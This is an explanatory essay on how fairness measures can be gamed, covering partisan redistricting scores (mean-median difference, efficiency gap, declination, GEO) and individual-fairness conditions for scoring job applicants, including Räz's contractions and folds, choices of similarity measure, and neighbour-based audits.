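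The cracked map is still not the fairer one in most years. On a cracked map, Democrats win two seats in an exceptional year and none in an ordinary one, while on Map 1 they can expect one in either. Donald Trump had carried each of the old districts by at least 18 points in 2024. As Alberty noted, Democrats would have had to defend two narrowly won seats in 2028, possibly without the same opposition to a lame-duck president. The partisan bias test measures only the exceptional year.

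Republican leaders had considered asking voters that November to amend the state constitution so that the power to pass initiatives would be "co-equal" with the legislature's. In July they decided not to pursue the amendment that year, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah lawmakers now won't pursue constitutional amendment to change ballot initiative power* (2026).

### Searching for extreme maps within the bounds

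Utah's test was a poor fit for an unusual state, so a better score might still be safe to use as a pass mark elsewhere. Ratliff and colleagues tested this by deliberately attempting fairness gerrymandering. They chose four scores, set an acceptable range for each, and had a computer look for maps within that range on which one party won as many districts as possible.

Two of the scores were the mean-median difference and the efficiency gap. The third, declination, is calculated from a graph of the districts in order of one party's vote share. One line runs from the average of the districts the party loses to the 50% mark at the point where its wins begin. A second line runs from there to the average of the districts it wins. Declination compares the angles of the two lines on a scale from −1 to 1. If a party loses narrowly and wins by huge margins, the second line is much steeper than the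 first, which is a sign of packing and cracking. In the four-district example, the two lines for the map with a Democratic district are equally steep, so its declination is zero. The cracked map has no declination because Democrats win no districts, so the second line can't be drawn.

The fourth score, GEO (Geography and Election Outcome), also depends on which districts are neighbours. It counts how many more districts a party could make competitive by trading vote shares between neighbouring districts, within statistically reasonable limits and without giving up any district it already wins. A high count means the party could do much better on a slightly different map. For the experiment, Ratliff and colleagues divided the difference between the two parties' counts by the number of districts.

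For the efficiency gap, the experiment used the 8% limit proposed by the score's creators. That score can't exceed 50%, so the limit is 16% of its maximum. The experiment applied the same proportion to the other three scores, which gave limits of 8% for the mean-median difference and 0.16 for declination and the GEO ratio.

The search used a method called short bursts. It starts with a map whose score is within the bounds and makes ten random changes in a row, keeping the score within the bounds each time. Of the resulting maps, it picks the one on which the chosen party wins the most districts and starts the next ten changes from there. Short bursts can pass through worse maps on the way to better ones, whereas a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a map that no single change would improve. Each run had 5,000 steps, and there were normally ten runs for every combination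 of map, party and score. The experiment covered 18 maps in six states, using votes from one past statewide election in each state.

These are the most seats the search found for each party in Texas, with votes from the 2014 U.S. Senate race, and in Pennsylvania, with votes from the 2016 one:

| Map (seats) | Party | No bound | Mean-median | Efficiency gap | Declination | GEO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
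| Texas, U.S. House (36) | Democratic | 16 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| | Republican | 34 | 34 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Texas, state house (150) | Democratic | 58 | 58 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| | Republican | 124 | 124 | 123 | 109 | 113 |
| Pennsylvania, U.S. House (18) | Democratic | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| | Republican | 15 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Pennsylvania, state house (203) | Democratic | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
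| | Republican | 145 | 145 | 123 | 120 | 130 |

The mean-median bound had almost no effect, lowering the maximum on only one of the 18 maps, Pennsylvania's for the U.S. House, by one Democratic seat. A stricter limit, such as Utah's 2%, would not have helped much in Texas, where the search found congressional maps with a mean-median difference of about 0.3% on which Democrats won anywhere from eight to 16 seats. In Pennsylvania, an 8% limit would have allowed even the 2011 map, whose difference was 6.2%.

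The other three scores did limit the number of seats a party could win on many maps, and they limited Republicans more than Democrats. In Pennsylvania, they cut the Republican maximum for the U.S. House from 15 seats to 11 or 12. In Michigan, the maximum fell from 12 of 13 seats to eight under the efficiency gap and declination, and to ten under the GEO ratio. The efficiency gap limits seats because its formula includes the seat share. Republicans had 50.7% of Pennsylvania's two-party vote in the 2016 race, so if turnout were equal in every district, an 8% limit on the gap would allow them about 59% of the seats. The search reached 61% on both Pennsylvania maps in the table, which is possible because turnout varies between districts.

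Ratliff and colleagues concluded that all four scores can be gamed, since for each one the search reached a party's maximum within the bounds on at least one map. For each chamber in Pennsylvania, they also found a single map that satisfied all four bounds and gave Democrats the most seats possible. But these maps are weak examples of gaming. Democrats had 49.3% of the vote, and their maximum in the state house was 98 of 203 seats, or 48%. The bounds didn't limit them because even their best result was roughly proportional. The Texas state house is more worrying, because the efficiency gap allowed Republicans 123 seats, one fewer than the most the search could find.

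The experiment also had looser rules than most mapmakers face. Congressional districts could deviate from the ideal population by 5% and could split counties freely. The searches also sometimes missed the true maximum. In three cases, a search with a bound found one more seat than the search without it.

### Why symmetry scores do not follow seats

The mathematics behind the weakness of Utah's two symmetry tests appears in DeFord and Veomett (2025), in *Bounds and Bugs*. They worked out every value of partisan bias and the mean-median difference that is possible for a given share of votes and seats, assuming equal turnout and any distribution of voters. If a party has a vote share V above one half and a seat share S of at least one half, its partisan bias can lie anywhere in this range:

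(1 − S)(V − ½)/(1 − V) − ½ < partisan bias < S − ½

Positive values mean the map favours the party. If a party with 60% of the vote wins every seat, its bias can be anything from −50 to +50 points, including zero, as with the Republicans on the cracked map. If it wins only half the seats, the range is −37.5 to 0. The score can therefore indicate a stronger bias against the party when it wins every seat than when it wins half.

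The results are even stranger for larger majorities. When turnout is equal, a party with 80% of the vote always wins at least 60% of the seats. If it wins less than two-thirds of them, which is low for its share of the vote, the formula can produce only positive values, so the map counts as biased in the party's favour.

The mean-median difference has a similar defect. When a party has 60% of the vote, the difference can reach 35 points in its favour if it wins three-quarters of the seats, but only 10 points if it wins every seat. A party can therefore take more seats without making its score worse.

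These ranges come from invented distributions of votes, many of which a real state's geography rules out. DeFord and Veomett therefore also tested the scores on 18 real maps and found that the scores could again fail to detect extreme numbers of seats. This is a practical danger because people treat a score of zero as a target. A guide for Michigan's redistricting commissioners told them to minimise the mean-median difference, among other scores. In 2021 the U.S. House passed H.R. 1, which would have made partisan bias of more than one seat evidence of undue favouritism in states with 20 or fewer districts. The bill, which did not become law, named the mean-median difference among the measures that could be used.

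Using both scores, as Utah did, adds little protection. DeFord and Veomett note that the two scores can never show advantages for opposite parties, and that when the mean-median difference is exactly zero, partisan bias must also be zero.

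## A job-applicant score altered without breaking individual fairness

Ratliff and colleagues found lopsided maps by trial and error, checking at every step that a score stayed within its limit. Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, didn't need such checks when he altered the scores of imaginary job applicants, because he used rules that he had proved can't break individual fairness. He started with a score between 0 and 1 for how well each applicant suited the job, and assumed that any two applicants' scores differed by no more than the applicants themselves did. He then changed the scores so that this remained true but one group's scores fell behind.

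### Changes that never increase a distance

Petra and Quentin, the two applicants 0.1 apart on the similarity measure, passed with results that differed by 0.08. If someone changes everybody's score by a rule that never moves two scores further apart, Petra and Quentin will still differ by at most 0.08 and pass again. So will every other pair. In symbols, with M(p) for a person's original score and φ (phi) for the rule:

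|φ(M(p)) − φ(M(q))| ≤ |M(p) − M(q)| ≤ d(p, q)

The first inequality is the property of the rule, which mathematicians call non-expansive, and the second is individual fairness for the original score. Someone can apply the rule without knowing anything about the similarity measure d, so choosing d more carefully gives no protection if the original score is individually fair under it.

In a 2022 draft of his paper, Räz wrote that a change preserves the condition if and only if it is non-expansive. The "only if" applies to rules that must preserve the condition for every possible starting score. With a particular starting score, a change can still move two people further apart without violating the condition, as when Petra and Quentin go from 0.08 to 0.1 apart.

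Dwork and colleagues presented this kind of stability as an advantage of their definition. In their credit card example, if the tracking network's sorting of visitors into market segments satisfies individual fairness, two similar visitors will have similar chances of seeing each card, whatever the company does with the segments. But this stability also means that a company can process fair scores in order to hurt someone and still satisfy the definition.

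The simplest non-expansive rules do the same thing to everyone. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two. In one, a college admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. In the other, the makers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Fleisher considers both unfair because each person could reasonably object to an arbitrary change for the worse. He concludes that treating similar people similarly is at best a necessary condition for fairness.

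Räz points out that neither system need be discriminatory. He uses a definition on which discrimination means putting people from a socially salient group at a relative disadvantage because they belong to it. A uniform shift could do this if a group's members cluster just above the cut-off and the cut-off doesn't change, but a firm that shifted all its scores would more likely shift the cut-off too. He also considers reflections, which flip the whole scale around a point c: φ(x) = 2c − x. A reflection keeps every distance the same but gives the best applicants the worst scores, so an accurate score would become inaccurate. His main results therefore concern changes to only part of the scale.

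### When a change counts as gerrymandering

Räz knew of no earlier general definition of fairness gerrymandering, so he wrote one. Let R be the original scores and R′ the altered ones. Let F be the fairness measure that someone is gaming and F′ a different one. F can be gerrymandered to degree ε (epsilon) if some change leaves F as it was and, for two groups a and b,

|F′(R′, a) − F′(R, a)| − |F′(R′, b) − F′(R, b)| = ε, where ε is above zero.

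The degree ε is how much more the change moves group a than group b on the second measure, F′. For example, if F′ is the average score, and group a's average falls by 0.055 while group b's falls by 0.035, then ε is 0.02. How much that difference matters depends on the context.

The definition of gerrymandering does not depend on motive. Räz calls it malignant if someone made the change in order to affect the second measure, and non-malignant if the effect was unintended.

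The definition compares only the sizes of two changes, so some beneficial changes also count as gerrymandering. If group a had started 0.02 ahead, the same change would have made the groups' averages equal, but it would still count as gerrymandering to degree 0.02. This ambiguity disappears when the groups start with equal averages, because any gap is then new.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still uses the term to mean hidden unfairness to subgroups, the narrower sense that Kearns and colleagues gave it.

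### Contracting part of the scale

A local contraction gives everyone between two scores, t and t′, the same score t*, which lies somewhere in that range. It then shifts everyone else to close the space:

- Above t′: φ(x) = x − (t′ − t*)
- From t to t′: φ(x) = t*
- Below t: φ(x) = x + (t* − t)

Contracting the 0.4–0.5 range to 0.4 lowers every score above that range by 0.1. An applicant at 0.47 drops to 0.4, one at 0.8 drops to 0.7, and one at 0.3 stays at 0.3.

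The rule also has to shift people outside the range. Two applicants might score 0.49 and 0.51 and also be 0.02 apart on the similarity measure. If a firm lowered the first score to 0.40 but left the second at 0.51, the scores would be 0.11 apart and the pair would fail the fairness check. If the rule also lowers the second score to 0.41, the pair passes.

The new score rises at the same rate as the original score below and above the range, and stays constant inside it. The gap between two applicants' new scores is therefore never larger than the gap between their original scores.

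Räz argued in his draft that a contraction can discriminate against a group concentrated in the range because it erases the differences between the group's members. An applicant who earned 0.49 now looks no better than one who earned 0.41.

### Folding it

A fold reverses the order of scores within the range:

- Above t′: φ(x) = x − 2(t′ − t)
- From t to t′: φ(x) = 2t − x
- Below t: φ(x) = x

In the range from 0.5 to 0.6, applicants who scored 0.52 and 0.58 now score 0.48 and 0.42. The weaker applicant, who had trailed by 0.06, now leads by the same amount. Individual fairness limits the distance between two scores but does not specify who should be ahead, so the pair still passes.

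Altering the scores is like folding a strip of paper at 0.5 and back again at 0.6, so that part of it lies in three layers. Applicants at 0.42, 0.58 and 0.62 all end up at 0.42. Folding the strip flat can't move two points on it further apart, so the gap between two applicants' scores can't grow. Räz proves this formally by checking all six ways in which two scores can fall into the three parts of the scale. It also follows from how the new score changes as the original increases. The new score rises, falls and rises again, always at the same rate as the original, so it can't change by more than the original does.

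### Two groups that start level

Contracting or folding a range of scores can create a gap between groups whose average scores were equal. Suppose a firm scores two groups of applicants, a and b. The top 30% of each group have the same scores, spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9. Half of group a scores between 0.4 and 0.5, while most of group b scores just below 0.4. Someone then contracts the 0.4–0.5 range to its lower end, or folds it.

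| Share of group a | Share of group b | Original score | After contraction | After fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| none | 60% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.3 (reversed) |
| 30% | 30% | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

These are the averages:

| | Group a | Group b | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0 |
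| After contraction | 0.425 | 0.445 | 0.02 |
| After fold | 0.370 | 0.410 | 0.04 |

The contraction lowers scores in the middle range by an average of 0.05. That range contains 50% of group a but only 10% of group b, so group a's average score falls by 0.02 more than group b's. The top applicants lose 0.1 each, but they make up the same share of both groups, so their losses don't affect this difference.

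The general formula works the same way. An applicant in the range with score r loses r − t, and everyone above the range loses its full width, t′ − t. Let a(r) be the density of group a's scores at r, meaning how thickly its members cluster there, and b(r) the same for group b. Group a's average then falls by

∫ (r − t) a(r) dr + (t′ − t) × (share of group a above t′),

where the integral runs from t to t′. Group b's loss has the same form. If both groups have the same share above t′, subtracting one loss from the other removes the second term and leaves the gap:

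∫ (r − t) [a(r) − b(r)] dr

In the example, half of group a is spread over a range 0.1 wide, so its density there is 5. Group b's density is 1. The gap is 4 × ∫ (r − 0.4) dr from 0.4 to 0.5, or 4 × 0.005 = 0.02.

A fold doubles the gap because it moves each applicant in the range as far below t as they were above it, so each loses 2(r − t) instead of r − t. Applicants above the range also lose twice as much, but again equally in both groups.

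Räz also counts the pairs of applicants within each group whose order each change disturbs. With 100 applicants in each group, the contraction creates 1,225 tied pairs in group a and 45 in group b. The fold reverses those pairs instead of tying them. It also moves five group b applicants, who had scored above 0.45, behind the 60 at 0.35, which reverses another 300 pairs in that group. Räz's theorem on reversals avoids this complication by assuming that the two groups have the same scores just above and just below the folded range.

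His count covers only pairs within one group, so it misses some of the harm in this example. The 25 people in the better half of group a's middle applicants ranked ahead of the 60 group b applicants at 0.35 before the fold, but rank behind them after it.

### What it takes, and who else is affected

These changes can't target a group directly, because they treat any two people with the same score identically, so they work only if the groups' scores are distributed differently. If group a and group b were equally common at every score, the integral would be zero and no contraction or fold could separate their averages. Räz accepts that individual fairness protects a group well when its scores resemble those of a group the gerrymanderer wants to spare.

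The theorem on the gap also assumes that the two groups have the same share of members above the range. A moderate difference in these shares changes only the size of the gap. But if group b had 50% of its members above the range and group a still had 30%, the contraction would lower both averages by 0.055 and open no gap. If group b's share were above 50%, its average would fall more than group a's.

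The contraction also takes 0.1 from every top applicant and lowers group b's average by 0.035. Räz notes in his draft that a gerrymanderer has to weigh such side effects against the gain. But the firm can avoid these losses by contracting the range to 0.5 instead of 0.4, which makes everyone's new score 0.1 higher. The top applicants then keep their original scores, everyone else gains something, and group a still ends up 0.02 behind.

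A fold also makes the score less accurate. If the original ranking was right, every pair inside the folded range is now in the wrong order. The loss of accuracy is smaller than with a reflection of the whole scale, and in the example the top 30% of each group stay ahead of everyone else. A firm that hires only from the top would therefore hire the same people with or without the fold. If it also needs people from the middle, it will pass over better applicants for worse ones.

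Räz compares the result to Dwork and colleagues' self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm interviews strong men but weak women, so the women build up a bad record. The comparison is only partly right, because a fold would promote weaker applicants over stronger ones among both the men and the women in the range. It would give women a bad record only to the extent that more of them have scores in that range.

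### Contractions nobody planned

It is hard to think of an innocent reason to reverse the middle of a ranking. Contractions that keep everyone in order are more natural, and Räz suggests they may arise when someone normalises scores or sorts people into equal-sized risk bins. They create smaller gaps than folds, but he thinks they may be the greater worry. An auditor can detect a fold by checking whether the new scores rank people in the old order, but this check will miss such a contraction.

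A contraction need not create ties. Suppose someone squeezes the range from 0.4 to 0.5 to half its width and shifts the higher scores down by 0.05 to match. Each applicant in the range loses half as much as under the full contraction, so the gap is 0.01. All applicants keep their places in the ranking.

Normalisation makes equal averages unequal only if it squeezes some parts of the scale more than others. Multiplying all the scores by 0.8, for instance, brings every pair closer together but leaves equal averages equal.

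Risk bins do that, but most of them would fail the condition. HireVue, which sells software for recorded job interviews, describes a typical arrangement in its *Explainability Statement* (2022). It sorts candidates into a top tier (67–100%), a middle tier (36–66%) and a low tier (0–33%). Recruiters advance the top tier, watch the middle tier's interviews before deciding, and watch the low tier's only if they have too few candidates. Everyone within a tier gets the same treatment, as in a contraction. But treatment changes abruptly between tiers, so candidates at 66% and 67% are treated differently despite being almost identical.

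In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. If a population has no gaps, so that a chain of tiny differences connects any two people, a score limited to separate values satisfies individual fairness only if it gives everybody the same value, because each step along the chain allows a change too small to reach the next value. A real pool of applicants is finite and has gaps, so a binned score can pass if its values are close enough together. With thousands of applicants, the values would have to be so close that binning would hardly be useful.

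Caps and floors are a better example of an innocent contraction. A firm might count every score above 0.9 as 0.9 because it doubts that the test can separate the best applicants. This contracts the top of the scale, and no other scores have to shift because none are above the contracted range. The capped score satisfies individual fairness if the original did. If one group has more members above 0.9, its average falls further.

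Employers have also treated a range of scores as equal for the opposite purpose. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline on hiring methods, describes banding, in which the employer treats all scores within a given range as equivalent, which reduces the disadvantage to minority applicants. Banding was an alternative to comparing applicants only with others of the same ethnic group or gender, which some employers did until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed it. The factor r − t in the integral shows that whether a contraction helps or hurts a group depends on where its members' scores lie. People near the top of a range lose the most when it contracts to a single score, so a group clustered near the bottom gains on a group clustered near the top.

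### Rules that would catch these changes

A defender of individual fairness could reply that it was only meant to be one requirement among several. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, treats it as a necessary condition for the sake of argument, and points out that a necessary condition isn't undermined when an unfair system satisfies it. By that standard, Räz's examples refute only the claim that individual fairness is sufficient for fairness. That claim still matters in practice, because an auditor may check nothing else. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness without looking at group results could make disparities between groups worse.

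Some newer measures would not help. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, note that most definitions of individual fairness are still pairwise. They instead propose a measure for each person, which compares that person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. But they prove that if every pair of neighbours passes the pairwise condition, the gap between the two is also bounded. If neighbours are people at most 0.05 apart, then after a contraction or a fold nobody's score can differ from the neighbours' average by more than 0.05. Zhao and Ng present their measure as a looser version of the pairwise condition, useful for finding individuals with odd results, and not as a defence against manipulation.

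Räz suggests requiring scores to preserve order where that matters. Ben-David and colleagues discuss a similar rule from earlier research, under which a system may not prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. A fold breaks this rule if the original order was right. A full contraction produces only ties, so it satisfies the rule as worded. Their formula for the rule also forbids ties, which would rule out almost any yes-or-no decision, since a firm that rejects two people of different ability has treated them the same. The half-width squeeze satisfies both versions.

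Another option is to add Eva's inverse condition, which requires two people's scores to differ by at least as much as the people do. He finds it at least as compelling as the original condition, because if women reoffended much less often than men, predicting similar rates for both would be plainly unfair. Together, the two conditions require the distance between any two scores to equal the distance between the people. This rules out contractions and folds, which bring some people's scores closer together, but still permits a reflection of the whole scale.

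The combined condition is also too strict for most purposes. Suppose three applicants have different strengths, and the similarity measure puts each 0.1 from the other two. No single score could satisfy the condition, because no three numbers are all 0.1 apart.

That leaves checks on groups. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with a suitable group measure. In the two-group example, statistical parity would catch the gap, but comparing pairs of applicants would not. A member of group a who lost out through the contraction could not point to a similar applicant whom the firm had treated better. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness, but no small set of people can prove a violation of parity, because adding or removing others can change the verdict.

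Parity's drawback is that it requires equal average scores even if the groups differ in the share of members who suit the job. Eva prefers base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference in the share of their members who really have the trait being scored. If the same share of each group suits the job, a gap of 0.02 fails. A change that only swapped scores within a group would pass, but Eva expects other group measures, such as error rates, to detect large-scale swapping. All of these checks except parity require knowing who was really suitable, and a firm seldom learns that about the applicants it rejected.

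## Choosing the similarity measure so that almost any score passes

Räz's contractions and folds change a score but keep the similarity measure fixed. A firm that can choose the measure can pass more easily by keeping whatever score it likes and picking a measure that allows it. Räz used two extreme measures to show this.

### Three applicants and two extreme measures

Suppose Rosa applies for the accounting job along with Petra and Quentin. On a reasonable measure, Petra and Quentin are 0.1 apart, while Rosa, who has much less experience, is 0.5 from Petra and 0.45 from Quentin. What Räz calls the trivial measure puts all people at distance 0 from each other, while the discrete measure puts any two different people at distance 1.

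| Scores (Petra, Quentin, Rosa) | Trivial measure | Reasonable measure | Discrete measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.70, 0.62, 0.30 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.00, 1.00, 0.50 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The trivial measure permits no difference between two people's scores, so only a constant score passes. Under the discrete measure, any two people are at distance 1, so their scores may differ by up to 1. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that, so every score in this range passes.

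The proof assumes that no two people have identical records, since two applicants with identical records would be at distance 0. Räz calls this having unique identifiers, and his examples include a full DNA sequence, a fingerprint and a picture of someone's face. On a résumé, the name may be enough. If the firm's measure is discrete and includes names, two résumés that differ only in the name are at distance 1, and the firm can score one 0 and the other 1.

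Few firms would defend the discrete measure, but Räz points out that other measures can have the same problem to a lesser degree. The more weight a measure puts on features that distinguish individuals, the more differently a firm may treat them. If the firm also counted which universities Petra and Quentin attended, and that put them 0.4 apart, it could score them 0.7 and 0.3 and still pass.

### Comparing people by their true suitability

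One way to limit the firm's choice is to base the measure on what the score is supposed to predict. Räz calls his version absolute individual fairness. If two applicants are equally likely to be suitable for the job, given everything in the data, they must have the same probability of receiving each score, even if their other features differ.

The condition applies only to exact ties. If Petra and Quentin each have a 70% chance of doing the job well, the firm must treat them the same. But if Quentin's chance is only 69.9%, they are at distance 1 and the firm can treat them as differently as it likes.

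The condition therefore restricts a firm less when its data are more detailed. If the firm knows only whether applicants have a degree, they fall into at most two groups, and the firm must treat everyone within a group the same. If it has hundreds of details about each applicant, hardly any two will have exactly the same chance, and almost any score passes. Räz supports this with the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, which limits how far most kinds of data can be summarised without losing information. That theorem is about repeated samples from one distribution, so it doesn't clearly apply to individual applicants, but the point about exact ties doesn't depend on it.

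A stricter version could use the difference between two people's chances as their distance. Petra and Quentin would then be 0.001 apart, so their scores would have to be almost equal. But an auditor would need to know those chances, and a firm rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

### A measure the public can see

Dwork and colleagues wanted a public similarity measure that people could revise, not one the firm chose for itself. It was meant to reflect who is truly similar or, failing that, society's best current approximation. They argued that many institutions already use such measures, including credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admissions, and should publish them. A firm that set its own measure would be like Utah's legislature, which enacted the fairness test in S.B. 1011 together with a map that met the test's main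 requirement.

Publishing the similarity measure would probably prevent the extreme cases, because a firm would have to say openly that no two applicants are alike, or that an applicant's name matters for accounting. Räz agrees that people should make their choices about fairness explicit. But he argues that they could do so in other ways, such as his rule about preserving order, and that it is unclear why they must express these choices as distances between people.

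Publishing the similarity measure also helps less when the measure is less extreme. A formula with weights for 20 features may look reasonable to every reader, but few could tell which scores it would allow.

Fleisher objects that nobody can build the similarity measure without first deciding what is fair. He imagines two universities that use race in admissions. At one, a system trained on past decisions prefers white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. At the other, the system adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to make up for bias in the test and less access to preparation, so it might count a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. Each university can construct a measure under which its system satisfies individual fairness. Distinguishing the two systems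 requires a moral judgement about when race may count, which the individual fairness condition does not provide.

This is a serious objection to individual fairness as a definition of fairness, which is Fleisher's main target, but it is less serious for an auditor. Fleisher accepts that once people have made their moral judgements, a similarity measure can combine them and help identify decisions that contradict them.

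### Applicants who do not fit on one scale

Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate measure exists. Two college applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. Her application is now slightly better than before, but the committee is still undecided, which seems reasonable.

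Now suppose Alice is the ideal applicant, and let d be the distance from her:

- The committee was undecided at first, so d(Bridget) = d(Claire with 1300).
- It is still undecided, so d(Bridget) = d(Claire with 1320).
- Claire has improved, so d(Claire with 1320) < d(Claire with 1300).

The first two lines make Claire's two distances equal, and the third makes them different, so no set of numbers satisfies all three. Fleisher concludes that values such as community and intellectual achievement are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale.

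The contradiction depends on treating indecision as equal distance. A committee might instead be able to place Bridget only somewhere between 0.25 and 0.35, while Claire moves from 0.300 to 0.299. An auditor could pick any number in Bridget's range and get a usable limit, but whoever picks the number would then have discretion over how differently the university may treat the two applicants. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a ranking that leaves some people unranked against each other, though he notes that this would place weaker limits on how people are treated.

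### Learning a measure from human judgements

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, say the use of individual fairness has been limited because a similarity measure is hard to obtain. Their method learns one from experts' answers to questions such as whether one patient's chest X-ray is more like a second patient's or a third's in its evidence of pneumonia. People often find such comparisons easier than putting a number on how similar two X-rays are. An earlier method by Ilvento needed a few of those numbers as well as comparisons, and it required every comparison to be correct.

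Olson and colleagues allow for experts' mistakes by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcomes of comparisons. In their version, the expert is more likely to answer correctly when the two distances differ a lot. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert picks the nearer case about 73% of the time. The algorithm then searches for the feature weights that make the experts' answers most likely. Olson and colleagues proved that its estimate approaches the true measure as the number of people in the data grows.

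The proof assumes that a true measure exists, that it is a weighted distance between features, and that experts err at random. Fleisher had already questioned the last assumption. Averaging more answers removes random errors, but not a bias that most of the experts share. If they tend to see a Black applicant and an equally qualified white one as less alike than they are, the algorithm will learn that bias as part of the measure. Fleisher therefore recommends combining learned measures with checks on groups, which can reveal biases that show up only in the totals.

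*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition so that only similar subpopulations, not all similar individuals, must receive similar treatment. This works without learning the whole measure, even for measures that no algorithm could learn, but someone still has to supply a small number of randomly sampled distances.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, collected judgements about real cases from COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of criminal defendants named after a program that predicts reoffending. For Black and white defendants separately, ten annotators judged whether the two people in each of 500 pairs were similar, using profiles that left out race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a similarity measure for each group to the majority's answers, which left out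 the judgements of annotators who disagreed with the majority.

If each group has its own similarity measure, no rule covers a pair of one Black and one white defendant. Shah points out that such rules would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other. So the choice of which pairs to compare can matter more than the distances within them.

### How large a gap to allow

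Shah used a simpler form of the condition, in which two people count as similar if their distance is at most 1, and similar people's scores may differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. A small change in distance near 1 can therefore greatly change how far the scores must move. Suppose two people score 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. If their distance is just under 1, fixing the violation means moving both scores toward each other by 0.45. If it is just over 1, neither score has to change.

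To find out what tolerance people would accept, Shah asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents to each judge 200 pairs of similar defendants and say whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. The median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the study was too small to establish a difference between the groups. Individuals differed much more, and on a second way of estimating tolerance, the middle half of white respondents ranged from 0.035 to 0.178. Someone setting a tolerance could therefore cite real respondents to justify either a strict limit or one five times looser.

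Shah then trained models to keep score gaps small and tested them all against the median tolerances. Training with a looser tolerance of 0.1 gave a violation rate of 22% and an accuracy of 68.1%. Training with the median tolerances lowered these to 3% and 67.2%.

Shah also removed every observed violation without retraining, by shrinking each score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.47. Everyone stays on the same side of a cut-off at 0.5, so no decision changes and accuracy stays at 68.1%. The gaps between scores also shrink tenfold, which has the same effect on the audit as making the tolerance ten times looser. An auditor who looked only at violations and accuracy would miss that the scores had become much less informative as probabilities. Their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25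 that a model would get by giving everyone 0.5.

A tolerance can also loosen without anyone intending it. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make several predictions about hospital patients at once. Its audit compares scores across prediction tasks, so it only resembles a test of individual fairness. In such audits, the tolerance often depends on distances between cases in the model's internal representation. A model that spreads cases further apart in that representation gets a looser tolerance, so its measured bias falls even if its predictions are no more consistent.

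On MIMIC-III, a database of patient records, the tolerances derived separately from four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. Ding and colleagues then applied one shared tolerance to seven methods on a second database, eICU. The method that had ranked last for fairness moved to first, and the previous leader fell to second. The order of these two is uncertain because their bias scores were 0.300 and 0.307, with standard deviations of about 0.007 over only three runs. The 1.5-fold range in tolerances is enough reason not to derive a separate tolerance from each model.

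### Audits that compare neighbours

Similarity measures designed for a particular task are rare, so auditors commonly compare each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data (Maity, 2026, *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*). The auditor must still decide how to calculate distance and how many neighbours to include. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, used five neighbours and straight-line distance between features, which they chose "for simplicity". *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) used the same kind of distance but 100 neighbours.

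Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also tested the pairwise condition directly, ignoring the worst 1% of pairs to get a more stable result. With 1,000 applicants, almost 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs could then break the condition by any amount.

These choices affect the results. When Zhao and Ng increased the number of neighbours from five to 15, the same model's average consistency fell from 0.88 to 0.83. They also found people whom two neighbour-based audits rated in opposite ways. One person in a census dataset had a perfect score on an audit that compared yes-or-no predictions, but was among the worst 0.3% on one that compared probabilities. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) found that changing the type of distance made little difference to measured fairness in a hiring task but altered the result in fraud detection.

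Even after an auditor has settled all this, small errors in the data can change who counts as a neighbour. Maity worked out when this can't happen. If each person's features shift by at most ε, the distance between two people can change by at most 2ε, because both may move. At worst, a person's furthest neighbour becomes 2ε further away and the closest non-neighbour 2ε nearer. So if the closest non-neighbour was originally more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour, the person's neighbours stay the same, and so does the audit result.

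Maity tested this on COMPAS and on datasets about incomes and bank marketing, using ten neighbours and 30 rounds of random changes to the features while keeping the model's predictions fixed. When no feature record moved by more than 0.05, the gap between neighbours and outsiders shrank by at most 0.047, far less than the theoretical limit of 0.2. But many people's gaps were already small, especially in COMPAS, where the neighbours changed most and the audit was least stable. Swapping one neighbour out of ten can change a person's consistency score by up to 0.1.

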